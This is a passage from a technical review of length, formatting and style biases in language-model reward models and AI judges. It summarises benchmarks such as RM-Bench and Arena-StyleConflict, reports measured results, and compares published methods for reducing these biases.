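### How RM-Bench creates conflict pairs

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected 1,327 prompts in four domains, each with a good answer and a bad one. They produced the bad answers differently in each domain:

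- In chat, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and then inserted a factual error. People checked both versions.
- In mathematics and code, GPT-4o attempted each problem several times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect attempt.
- In safety, the good answer refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one that sounds alarming, and the bad answer does the opposite.

GPT-4o tends to write long answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The researchers had it remove the formatting from each answer and then summarise the plain version. Every answer therefore exists in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per prompt:

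| | Bad answer: concise | Bad answer: detailed | Bad answer: detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good answer: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Good answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Good answer: detailed, with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The hard comparisons are conflict pairs for style. A reward model that scored responses only on length and formatting would have 100% accuracy on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones.

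A reward model's score can depend very little on whether the content is correct. URM-LLaMa-3-8B, for example, gave 4.48 points to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66.

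The styles differ in length much more in chat than in code. A good chat answer averages 40 tokens in the concise style and 423 with Markdown, while a good code answer averages 503 and 664. The normal comparisons don't fully control for length, since the detailed bad answers in chat are about 16% longer than the good ones. Generator identity is also still a confound in the 284 prompts that call for a refusal, because GPT-4o wrote the good answers and an uncensored Llama model wrote the bad ones.

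### Scores at release

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. These are five of the top 20:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 84.0% | 73.2% | 53.0% | 70.0% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% | 64.9% |
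| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The last two models have almost the same average accuracy, but BTRM strongly favours the more elaborate style, while SOLAR, a chat model used here as a reward model, does slightly better when the good answer is the plainer one.

Log-odds give a rough idea of how much style counts. Skywork, the top-ranked model, had a normal accuracy of 74.7%, which is 1.08 in log-odds. The log-odds rose by 1.0 when the good answer had the advantage in style (89.0% accuracy) and fell by 1.2 when it had the disadvantage (46.6%). Style therefore mattered to Skywork about as much as the difference between a good answer and a bad one.

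A hard score near 50% can look like guessing even when it averages very different results. Skywork got only 28.4% of the hard comparisons right in mathematics and 30.7% in code, both worse than guessing. Good and bad answers in these domains may differ by a single step, which leaves the model little evidence of quality to weigh against a visible difference in style.

Scoring each quality separately did not solve this problem. Nemotron rates correctness and verbosity separately, so its correctness score should not depend on length. But Liu, Yao and colleagues found that this score clearly separated good answers from bad ones only in the safety domain.

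RM-Bench also looked for effects on policies, using four reward models trained on different preference datasets and a policy trained on each. Reward models with higher hard accuracy in chat had policies whose benchmark results depended less on length and formatting. Across tasks in mathematics, code and safety, RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the policies' performance, compared with 0.21 for the older RewardBench. Four reward models are a small sample, and neither correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The comparison also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, which may have affected the result.

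### Hard scores since then

In 2025, THU-KEG's *RM-Bench* code repository published results for DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before answering. R1 judged both answers together instead of scoring each one separately. Its accuracy was 85.3% overall and 80.2% on the hard comparisons. In code, its hard and overall scores were almost equal. In chat, it scored 72.6% on the hard comparisons and about 90% on the rest, as implied by its overall score, so style still affected its verdicts.

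Some ordinary reward models still lag behind. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way of editing reward models, but first measures five of them unedited. Four date from 2024, and the fifth, Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, is newer. The second column below shows their RM-Bench results, recalculated with equal weight for each domain.

| Reward model | RM-Bench hard, as reported | RM-Bench hard, domains equal | Arena-StyleConflict | JudgeBiasBench |
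|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 54.9% | 22.9% | 73.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 44.4% | 36.2% | 70.1% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 37.8% | 20.3% | 63.2% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 46.9% | 50.7% | 57.8% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 46.0% | 34.1% | 70.1% |
| Mean | 52.5% | 46.0% | 32.8% | 67.0% |

The reported mean of 52.5% is not reliable evidence of progress since 2024, because it weights every pair equally, while the original ranking weights every domain equally. Safety makes up a third of the prompts and is by far the easiest domain. The five models averaged 84.7% there, compared with 40.9% in mathematics, 32.4% in code and 26.1% in chat.

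Two of these models were also in the 2024 ranking, which provides a check on the effect of the weighting. RM-Mistral-7B scored 34.9% in that ranking and InternLM2-7B scored 45.1%. The recalculated figures are within 3 points of those scores, while the reported figures are about 10 and 13 points higher.

The problem persists in models that researchers still use, but these five are small and mostly old, so their results don't show how well the best reward models of 2026 would do. Formatting seems to cause part of the problem. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared answers with the same words, with and without Markdown, and identified ten internal features that respond to the formatting. Suppressing those features in six Llama-based reward models raised their hard scores by 7.3 points on average.

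### Conflict pairs from real votes

In RM-Bench, the correct answer can be verified, but a model rewrote the answers to create the styles. Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu, Miao and colleagues built, uses unedited answers and real votes. They started from a public collection of 140,000 comparisons by LMArena users and kept English, single-turn conversations without code that had a clear winner. They then selected pairs in which the user preferred the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much Markdown. The final test has 1,000 pairs.

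On average, the five reward models agreed with the user in only 32.8% of these pairs. The user preferred the shorter answer in every conflict pair, so always choosing the longer one would score 0%.

Some of these votes are mistakes, as with the conflict pairs in EmoPrefer, so even a perfect judge would not score 100%. Suppose the longer answer is truly better in 60% of comparisons and users pick the worse answer a quarter of the time. The shorter answer then wins 45% of the votes, and a third of those wins are mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with 67% of the selected votes, still about twice the models' average.

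The test also can't detect overcorrection. A model that always chose the shorter answer would score 100% without judging anything else, but it would fail RM-Bench's easy comparisons.

A single style test is a poor guide to a reward model's general resistance to style, because the models rank differently on different tests. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B is the best of the five on RM-Bench's hard comparisons and on JudgeBiasBench, which covers seven superficial qualities including length, assertiveness and flattery. But it is second worst on Arena-StyleConflict, where InternLM2-7B comes first despite being last on JudgeBiasBench.

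### Short and long solutions to the same problem

*One Bias After Another* compared concise and verbose correct answers to problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times. From the attempts at each problem, the researchers took one incorrect solution (184 words on average) and one correct solution (171 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution with more explanation and context, averaging 477 words.

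The table shows how often each reward model preferred each correct solution to the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution wins | Verbose correct solution wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

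DeBERTa scored at chance on the concise solutions, so its 83.7% accuracy on the verbose ones comes almost entirely from favouring length. The four newer models identified correct solutions much more accurately, but they overcorrected for length, and their accuracy fell by 7.5 to 25 points when the correct solutions were longer.

This penalty lowers accuracy, but every newer model still chose the verbose correct solution more than half the time. Some of the drop could also come from the rewriting, because an 8-billion-parameter model told to make a solution two or three times as long may add irrelevant material or new mistakes, which a good reward model should penalize.

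### The same model can favour and penalise length

The newer models look quite different when their scores are correlated with answer length. The first column below shows the correlation across pooled answers to many prompts in RewardBench 2. The other two show correlations among 64 answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2, pooled | AlpacaEval, same prompt | GSM8K, same question |
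|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.611 | 0.168 | 0.297 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 0.267 | 0.134 | 0.022 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.465 | 0.088 | −0.024 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.296 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.369 | −0.061 | 0.030 |

Skywork-V2-Llama-8B penalised the verbose solutions, yet its scores rose with length on RewardBench 2. AllenAI-Llama-8B penalised verbosity the most, but it had the third-highest correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 and a slightly negative one on AlpacaEval.

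These results need not contradict each other, because the GSM8K rewrites lengthen already complete solutions, while longer natural answers often contain more useful content.

Pooling prompts can also inflate the correlation, for example if a reward model gives higher scores to all answers on topics that need long explanations. On the AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation was 0.32 with prompts pooled and 0.10 within prompts. The smaller figure is more relevant to best-of-N, which chooses among answers to one prompt.

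Even an average of within-prompt comparisons can hide opposite biases on different prompts. A claim that a reward model "favours long answers" is therefore incomplete without details of which answers the test used and how it compared them.

### Sensitivity to a model's writing style

Length and formatting are easy to name, but a generator's style also includes its vocabulary and typical phrasing. *One Bias After Another* measured this without listing features. The researchers took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and used ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families to calculate how probable each answer was. For each of the ten models, they computed

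closeness to the model's style = log-probability per byte under that model − median of the same figure under the other nine

Subtracting the median removes what the models have in common, since a fluent, predictable answer is probable under all of them. A positive result means the text resembles this model's writing more than the others'. The researchers then correlated closeness with each reward model's scores.

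| Reward model | Average size of correlation | Most favoured style | Least favoured style |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.08 | Qwen2.5-7B (+0.27) | Gemma-2-9B (−0.12) |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 0.09 | Qwen2.5-7B (+0.24) | Llama-2-7B (−0.12) |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | Qwen2.5-7B (+0.18) | Gemma-2-9B (−0.23) |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B | 0.11 | Qwen2.5-7B (+0.25) | Llama-2-7B (−0.21) |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 0.12 | Qwen2.5-7B (+0.37) | Qwen2.5-0.5B (−0.20) |

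The average correlations are close to 0.1, but every reward model has at least one correlation with an absolute value of about 0.2 to 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in the score rankings that is associated with style, which is about 1% for the averages and 4% to 16% for the strongest correlations.

The researchers interpret this as a bias, but their measure does not hold quality constant. Qwen2.5-7B is a more capable model than Llama-2-7B, so answers that resemble its writing may be better. All five reward models favour the same style, which fits this explanation but would also fit a bias they share because of similar training data.

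The results also give little sign that reward models prefer the style of their base model. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B has a correlation of only 0.06 with the style of Qwen3-8B, its base model. A stronger test would have one model rewrite an answer in another model's style and check whether the reward model's score changes.

### Do current AI judges still favour long answers?

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges and found that answer length had almost no effect on their verdicts. The models came from nine providers, and several were released between January and March 2026. Each judge compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark with human labels, in both orders. The largest correlation between length difference and verdict was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini.

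The main test used only English text and one prompt format, and the researchers turned off built-in reasoning in seven models. They caution that the result doesn't show that verbosity bias has disappeared under other instructions or tasks. The result also concerns judges that compare two answers, so it doesn't apply to reward models that score one answer at a time.

The correlations are also surprisingly small, even for unbiased judges. In Mukherjee and Sitaram's tests, length alone predicted 62% of MT-Bench labels. If the longer answer wins 62% of human comparisons, a judge that agrees with people 83% of the time, and whose disagreements are unrelated to length, should choose the longer answer in about 58% of pairs. The correlation between being longer and winning would then be about 0.16.

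Norman and colleagues used the full difference in length, and their set of pairs may differ from Mukherjee and Sitaram's, so the figures need not match exactly. But a gap this large suggests that the measurement fails to capture the usual link between length and quality. Until someone explains the gap, the result is weak evidence that current judges ignore length. A better test would use pairs of equally good answers, or compare a judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer with its accuracy when it is shorter.

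## Which repairs to the data or the model work?

Several repairs make reward models clearly more accurate on conflict pairs. Most also reduce accuracy on pairs in which style and quality agree, so overall accuracy changes little. The tradeoff can still be worthwhile, because padding earns less reward when a policy is trained on the repaired scores. The main risk is overcorrection, especially when a repair treats length the same way on every prompt. Developers can change the data, the training or the finished model. Nearly all the evidence comes from text.

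### Deleting pairs

The simplest repair is to delete pairs until the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. When Singhal and colleagues tried this in 2023, it removed the length bias on WebGPT but left the reward model's accuracy close to chance, and on RLCD it barely changed the bias. Balancing wastes the deleted pairs and addresses only the feature the developers chose to balance.

Large-scale curation is a more ambitious repair. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the Skywork-V2 team selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million, and that its reward models reached state-of-the-art robustness to length and formatting on RM-Bench. But three Skywork-V2 models are among the models that penalised verbose correct solutions to school mathematics problems, so curation on this scale seems to have reversed the length bias in some settings.

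### Adding pairs that neither answer should win

Developers can also add pairs that differ in a superficial feature but not in quality. RRM (2025) adds neutral pairs, and Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) add counterfactual pairs aimed at length. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that both methods keep many added pairs even after filtering, so training takes more compute.

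Liu, Miao and colleagues adapted RRM to fine-tune five already-trained reward models. Average accuracy rose by 4.2 points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, 4.8 on Arena-StyleConflict and 4.6 on JudgeBiasBench. Fine-tuning on pairs made by rewriting answers to change one attribute gave smaller gains of 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points. Both methods made InternLM2-7B slightly worse on Arena-StyleConflict. Training a reward model with RRM from the start might give different results.

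*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such pairs help. It divides the features of an answer into core features, which determine quality, and spurious ones, which don't. A model can come to rely on a spurious feature either because the feature directly predicts which answer is preferred, or because it correlates with a core feature and picks up some of that feature's predictive power. Adding more pairs from the same source doesn't remove either cause.

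The proposed remedy is tie training. A tie here is a pair whose answers have the same core features but different spurious ones, and each answer is labeled the winner half the time. If m is the difference between their scores, the average loss is

loss on a tie = −½ × [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

The loss on a tied pair is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. Training on ties therefore pushes the model to stop responding to whatever distinguishes the two answers.

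Ties can determine weights that ordinary pairs leave undetermined. In the earlier example, a clip's score was a × quality + b × seconds, and ordinary pairs fixed only the sum a + 4b. If two equally good clips differ by four seconds, their scores differ by 4b. The loss on a tie between them is therefore lowest when b is zero, which puts all the weight on quality.

### Choosing which ties to use

Not all ties are equally useful. If a model already gives both answers the same score, training on that tie changes nothing. Some ties can increase reliance on spurious features, because correcting one feature may shift weight onto another. Moya and colleagues derive a formula for each tie's effect, but it requires the gradients and curvature of the training loss, which take a lot of computation for a language model.

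Their cheaper rule is to train a model on the ordinary pairs, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keep the ties with the largest score gaps. Under a simplified statistical model of the ties, they prove that no other rule based on the gaps alone does better on average. The expected benefit of a tie is then proportional to

m × tanh(m / 2)

A tie with a gap of 2 should therefore help about 12 times as much as one with a gap of 0.5. The developers then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties.

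Moya and colleagues tested the rule on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In one task, the model recommends one of two invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating, plus some random noise, determine which is better. Seven other facts, such as the building's age, don't affect quality but correlate with it in the training data, and the test data reverses that correlation. To make a tie, they copied the better hotel's profile and replaced those seven facts with another hotel's.

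The other task uses pairs from a public safety dataset, with the safe answer always preferred. The safe answer usually has more emojis than the other answer in training and fewer in testing. In this task, a tie pairs the safe answer with a copy that has no emojis.

| Test with the correlation reversed | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

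On the hotel data, training on 300 selected ties gave better results than training on 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as the selection approaches the whole pool, so the selection rule mainly saves training time.

In both tasks, a program can change the spurious features without affecting quality. Making an answer longer without making it better or worse is much harder, and Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties on natural data. The rule assumes that the ties are valid. If a lengthened answer is worse, the model may rightly score the two versions very differently, and the rule would pick that false tie first.

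### Reweighting the pairs

Wang, Donoway and Murfet keep the original pairs but change how much each one counts. Their method, called patterning, estimates how giving a pair more weight would affect the model's errors on a benchmark. They applied it to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 74,508 pairs from the Skywork preference dataset:

1. Train an ordinary reward model on the pairs.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of it by taking noisy training steps around the finished weights. For each version, record the loss on every training pair and on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard comparisons.
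3. For each training pair and each type of comparison, calculate the susceptibility, which is −covariance(loss on those comparisons, loss on the pair − average loss on all pairs). If the versions that fit a pair better also do better on hard comparisons, giving the pair more weight should reduce the hard loss.
4. Set a target, such as more loss on easy comparisons and less on hard ones, and solve for the smallest change in weights that should achieve it.
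5. Retrain on the reweighted pairs. If a pair's weight is negative, swap its label and use the size of the weight.

In symbols, the weight of pair j is

weight_j = 1 + α × (χ⁺ d)_j

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the table of susceptibilities, d is the target and α sets the strength of the change. One version had three targets, for the easy, normal and hard comparisons. Another had fifteen, because it treated five categories of prompt separately.

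| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the average hard score rose by 14.2 points and the average easy score fell by 14.0. Results differed widely between domains. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% in chat but stayed at about 29% in code.

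Reweighting also reversed the bias on RM-Bench's harmless but alarming-sounding requests, where the bad answer is a refusal. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on the easy comparisons and rose from 74.9% to 89.1% on the hard ones, so the reweighted model did better when the helpful answer was the plainer one.

Because each weight belongs to a specific pair, the researchers could look for the cause. In 2,112 training pairs, the rejected answer was a refusal and the preferred answer was at least twice as long. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of them had negative weights, which swapped their labels. Resetting the weights of all 2,112 pairs to 1 reduced the loss on the easy comparisons from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the overall gain on hard comparisons remained 14.6 points.

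Using fifteen targets avoided this problem without a manual fix, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points and 18.1% of the pairs had their labels swapped. Weights based only on length did worse than patterning. They pushed hard accuracy above easy accuracy and lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2 much more.

The weights transferred well to other sizes of Gemma 2, raising the hard score by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-parameter model and 13.6 points for the 27-billion-parameter model. They raised it by only 2.8 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Reusing the weights matters because computing them took about 2,000 hours on B200 graphics processors.

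RM-Bench's labels helped determine the weights, so the gain on RM-Bench is not an independent test. The researchers also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the targets. The transfer results show that the weights capture something about the data, but the transfer tests used the same questions, so they don't solve this problem.

### Separating length from quality during training

Developers can also leave the pairs unchanged and train a second model to capture the length signal. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained two reward models together and multiplied their outputs. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million, a higher learning rate and noise added to its input, all meant to make it learn simple patterns such as length. After training, they used only the main model. Nothing in this design refers to length directly, so the small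 model might learn some other simple pattern, possibly a useful one.

ODIN, from 2024, does refer to length. It is the method that the EmoPrefer audit adapted, but with only a content head and a length head. Without the audit's extra head for generator identity, the penalty is

penalty = |ρ(content head, length)| − ρ(length head, length)

where ρ is again a correlation. A correlation measures only straight-line relationships, however. If a content head overrates both very short and very long answers, its correlation with length could be zero.

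Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, use a stricter condition. They sort answers into bins by length and require the whole distribution of scores to be similar in every bin:

loss = Bradley–Terry loss + λ × sum over pairs of bins of MMD(scores in one bin, scores in the other)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference between two distributions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. MMD can detect the U-shaped bias that a correlation would miss. The same method works for any feature that can be sorted into bins.

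If longer answers are better on average, this version's equal score distributions would hide a real difference in quality. Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tested a conditional version, which compares preferred answers only with each other and does the same for rejected ones. It allows long answers to score higher on average if people prefer them more often.

In the clearest test, which concerned flattery, researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in the training pairs 80% of the time and to the rejected answer 20% of the time. They then trained policies with each reward model and sampled 50 answers per prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the phrase on 92.7% of prompts. The basic penalty reduced this to 62.6%, and the conditional version reduced it to 19.8%.

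The conditional penalty sometimes did worse than the basic one. The researchers also trained models to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular topic. On film reviews that mentioned the topic, average accuracy was 73.9% with the ordinary reward model, 88.0% with the basic penalty and 57.6% with the conditional one. On restaurant reviews, both penalties raised accuracy to well above 90%. It is hard to know beforehand which penalty will suit a dataset.

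For length itself, they plotted win rates for policies trained with many settings, and both versions did better overall than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. Stronger penalties also led the reward model to rank shorter answers higher, although that alone doesn't show its rankings were better.

### Fitting the curve

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* proposes FiMi-RM, which learns the shape of the length bias before removing it. Developers first train an ordinary reward model, bias included. They then train a small network that sees only an answer's length and predicts the reward model's score. Finally, they train the two in turns, eight steps at a time. The small network keeps tracking the remaining bias, and the reward model minimises

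loss = Bradley–Terry loss + |ρ(score, score predicted from length)|

The fitted curve rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens and sometimes falls slightly. A fixed penalty per token would fit this curve badly. If length adds 0.01 points per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, a 300-token answer gains 1 point from its length, but a penalty of 0.01 points per token would subtract 3.

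The researchers compared four methods on chat pairs from HH-RLHF, using two base models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, preferred answer longer | Qwen2.5-7B, preferred answer shorter | Gemma2-9B, preferred answer longer | Gemma2-9B, preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
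| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM comes closest to treating the two groups equally. But the four methods differ by less than 1.5 points in overall accuracy on either base model, so the repairs mostly moved errors from one group to the other. This test can't show whether the model now judges content better or only relies less on length.

Results from trained policies are more encouraging. The researchers had each reward model relabel 8,000 pairs and trained a policy on the new labels with DPO. GPT-4 then compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. With Qwen2.5-7B, the policy's win rate was 67.3% with FiMi-RM's labels, 63.2% with ODIN's and 61.7% with the ordinary reward model's. The FiMi-RM policy's answers were about 30% shorter than those of the policy trained on the ordinary model's labels. With Gemma2-9B, FiMi-RM led ODIN by only 0.4 points, although its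 answers were again shorter. Adjusted for length, FiMi-RM's lead over ODIN was 3.3 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 with Gemma2-9B.

FiMi-RM and ODIN calculate their correlations across answers to different prompts. Suppose a reward model overrates long answers to factual questions and underrates them when users ask for detailed plans. The two errors could cancel out, leaving almost no correlation for either method to remove.

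### Length terms in direct preference optimisation

DPO has no reward model to repair, so the correction has to go into the policy's own training. DPO treats the following quantity as an answer's score:

implicit score = β × log(new probability / old probability)

An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, a 100-token answer gains 1 and a 300-token answer gains 3. SamPO (2024) addresses this length effect by normalising the calculation per token. SimPO (2024) also normalises for length, and it drops the comparison with the old policy.

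Park and colleagues (2024) added an explicit length term instead. One can derive such a term by charging the policy a cost of α per token. The ideal policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to old probability × exp((score − α × length) / β). Solving this for the score and inserting it into the Bradley–Terry model gives

loss = −log σ(difference in implicit scores + α × difference in length)

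Both differences are the preferred answer's value minus the rejected one's. If α = 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer, the length term already contributes 1 point towards explaining the label, so training pushes the policy less strongly towards that answer. At equal implicit scores, the push falls from 0.50 to 0.27, whereas it rises to 0.73 if the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter.

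The policy can therefore learn from the labels without treating all of their preference for length as a preference for quality. But α sets the same penalty for every extra token on every prompt, including prompts that ask for a long and detailed answer.

### Editing a finished reward model

Some repairs need no retraining. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a local regression to answers of similar length to estimate how much of a score comes from length, then subtract that amount. Because the regression is local, the correction can account for a nonlinear relationship between length and score.

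*One Bias After Another* works inside the model instead. The last layer of a reward model represents an answer as a long list of numbers, h, and the score is usually a weighted sum of them. The researchers collected these lists for concise and verbose correct solutions to GSM8K problems. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction p that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from every answer:

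h_new = h − (p · h) × p

For DeBERTa, the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. Average accuracy on that benchmark across all five reward models tested fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. The researchers report that this loss is within their tolerance, but they had set the tolerance at 5 points, so a much larger loss could also have passed.

For models that penalised verbosity, removing the direction instead raised the correlation, as it should, from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork-V2-Llama-8B. In a separate test, the method also weakened the link between score and length among answers to the same prompt.

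Other biases are harder to separate from useful behavior. The researchers could not find a direction whose removal reduced agreement with users' false claims without reducing agreement with their correct ones or causing other harm. Removing directions related to stated confidence helped some models and hurt others. For Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, the correlation between the confidence level it preferred and the correctness of its choice rose from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-V2-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, a drop that half-strength removal avoided.

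Sun and colleagues' SteerRM finds its ten formatting features with a sparse autoencoder, using 500 answers that a language model wrote both with and without Markdown. It searches only the reward model's early layers, and sets those features to zero whenever the reward model scores an answer. The 7.3-point gain on RM-Bench's hard comparisons came with an average loss of 5.1 points on the easy ones and 1.0 on the normal ones. The same procedure also worked for politeness. Adding polite phrases to wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

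Features found in one model can overcorrect when applied to another. Features from a Skywork model raised the hard score of Tulu-3-8B-RM from 33.9% to 62.3%, but lowered its easy score from 91.9% to 54.2%. The features that Sun and colleagues found in Tulu itself changed both scores less, raising the hard score to 44.2% and lowering the easy score to 86.4%.

They also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers directly, without a sparse autoencoder. Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, which they attribute to formatting and content being entangled in the activations. That result doesn't rule out the method in *One Bias After Another*, which removes only as much of the direction as an answer contains, and only in the last layer. Direct subtraction removes the same amount from every answer in several layers, even if the answer has no formatting.

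### Choosing edits for each dataset

*BIASREDUCER*, the method of Liu, Miao and colleagues, prepares edits for several attributes and then chooses among them. The attributes are length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji use. For each, the method finds a direction C in which the reward model's internal representation changes as the attribute increases. It then adjusts the weights w that turn the representation into a score:

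w_new = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

With λ = 1, this gives the same scores as removing C from the last layer, so the edit is mathematically the same operation as the one in *One Bias After Another*. The methods differ in how they find the direction and how much of it they remove. Liu, Miao and colleagues choose a separate λ for each attribute, limited by how much accuracy falls on held-out preference pairs.

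For a new dataset, the method ranks the attributes by how closely the scores follow them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the edits for the top few. Choosing the edits requires answers but no preference labels, and a sample of 100 answers usually leads to the same choice as the full set.

The average accuracy of five reward models rose by 8.3 percentage points on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, 18.0 on Arena-StyleConflict and 6.9 on JudgeBiasBench. RM-Mistral-7B improved most, from 20.3% to 56.1% on Arena-StyleConflict. But RM-Bench's hard comparisons and Arena-StyleConflict can't detect overcorrection.

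Training policies on the scores partly tests the edit. Before training, a Qwen3-4B policy averaged 274 words per answer, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of its answers at 4.24 out of 10. Training on RM-Mistral-7B's original scores raised these figures to 331 words and 4.29, while training on the edited scores raised them to 285 words and 4.53. With a Llama policy, the edit shortened the answers and left their quality unchanged. The edit therefore reduced padding without an obvious loss of quality, though only one AI judge rated the answers.

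The ranking step measures how much an attribute affects the scores, but not whether it should. If the users behind a dataset want detailed answers, length may affect the scores strongly for good reason, and the method could still select it for removal.

### Prompts that need different corrections

According to *One Bias After Another*, Bu and colleagues (2025) observed that existing length corrections often overcorrect and lead to poor results later. Their method analyses each prompt and adjusts the influence of length accordingly. The results of Wang, Donoway and Murfet support this idea, because a single target for all prompts made their model worse at recognising helpful answers to harmless requests, while separate targets mostly avoided the problem.

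Adapting a repair to each prompt requires an estimate of how long the answer should be. If that estimate comes from the same preference pairs, it can inherit their confounds. People could instead state the desired length or write equally good answers of different lengths, but both require new data.

All of these repairs depend on some knowledge about the bias, and they differ in what developers must supply.

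| Repair | What developers need beforehand | New training? |
|---|---|---|
| Length balancing | Length of each answer | Yes |
| RRM and counterfactual pairs | A way to build suitable extra pairs | Yes |
| Selective Tie Learning | A pool of valid ties | Yes |
| Patterning | A labeled benchmark that exposes the bias | Yes |
| Product of two models | A bias simple enough for a small model to learn | Yes |
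| ODIN | Length of each answer | Yes |
| Binned penalty | The feature's value for each answer, and suitable bins | Yes |
| FiMi-RM | Length of each answer, but not the shape of the bias | Yes |
| Length term in DPO | Length of each answer and a price per token | Yes, of the policy |
| Local regression | Lengths and scores of many answers | No |
| Removing a direction | Answer pairs that differ in the feature, and access to the model's activations | No |
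| SteerRM | Matched pairs and a compatible sparse autoencoder | No |
| *BIASREDUCER* | A list of attributes, preference pairs and rewritten answers | Only of a small encoder |
| Prompt-dependent correction | An estimate of how much length should count on each prompt | Yes |

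## Can the effect of length be subtracted from a score?

The effect of length can be partly subtracted. A regression can estimate how much an AI system's longer answers helped it win, then predict its score at equal lengths. This changes only how the score is calculated from existing comparisons, so it works even when the judge can't be retrained, as with a closed model or a crowd of voters. The adjustment makes padding much less effective at raising a score. However, it corrects only for features that someone has measured, and it can lower the score for real quality when a longer answer wins because it contains more information.

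### A 60% win rate at equal length

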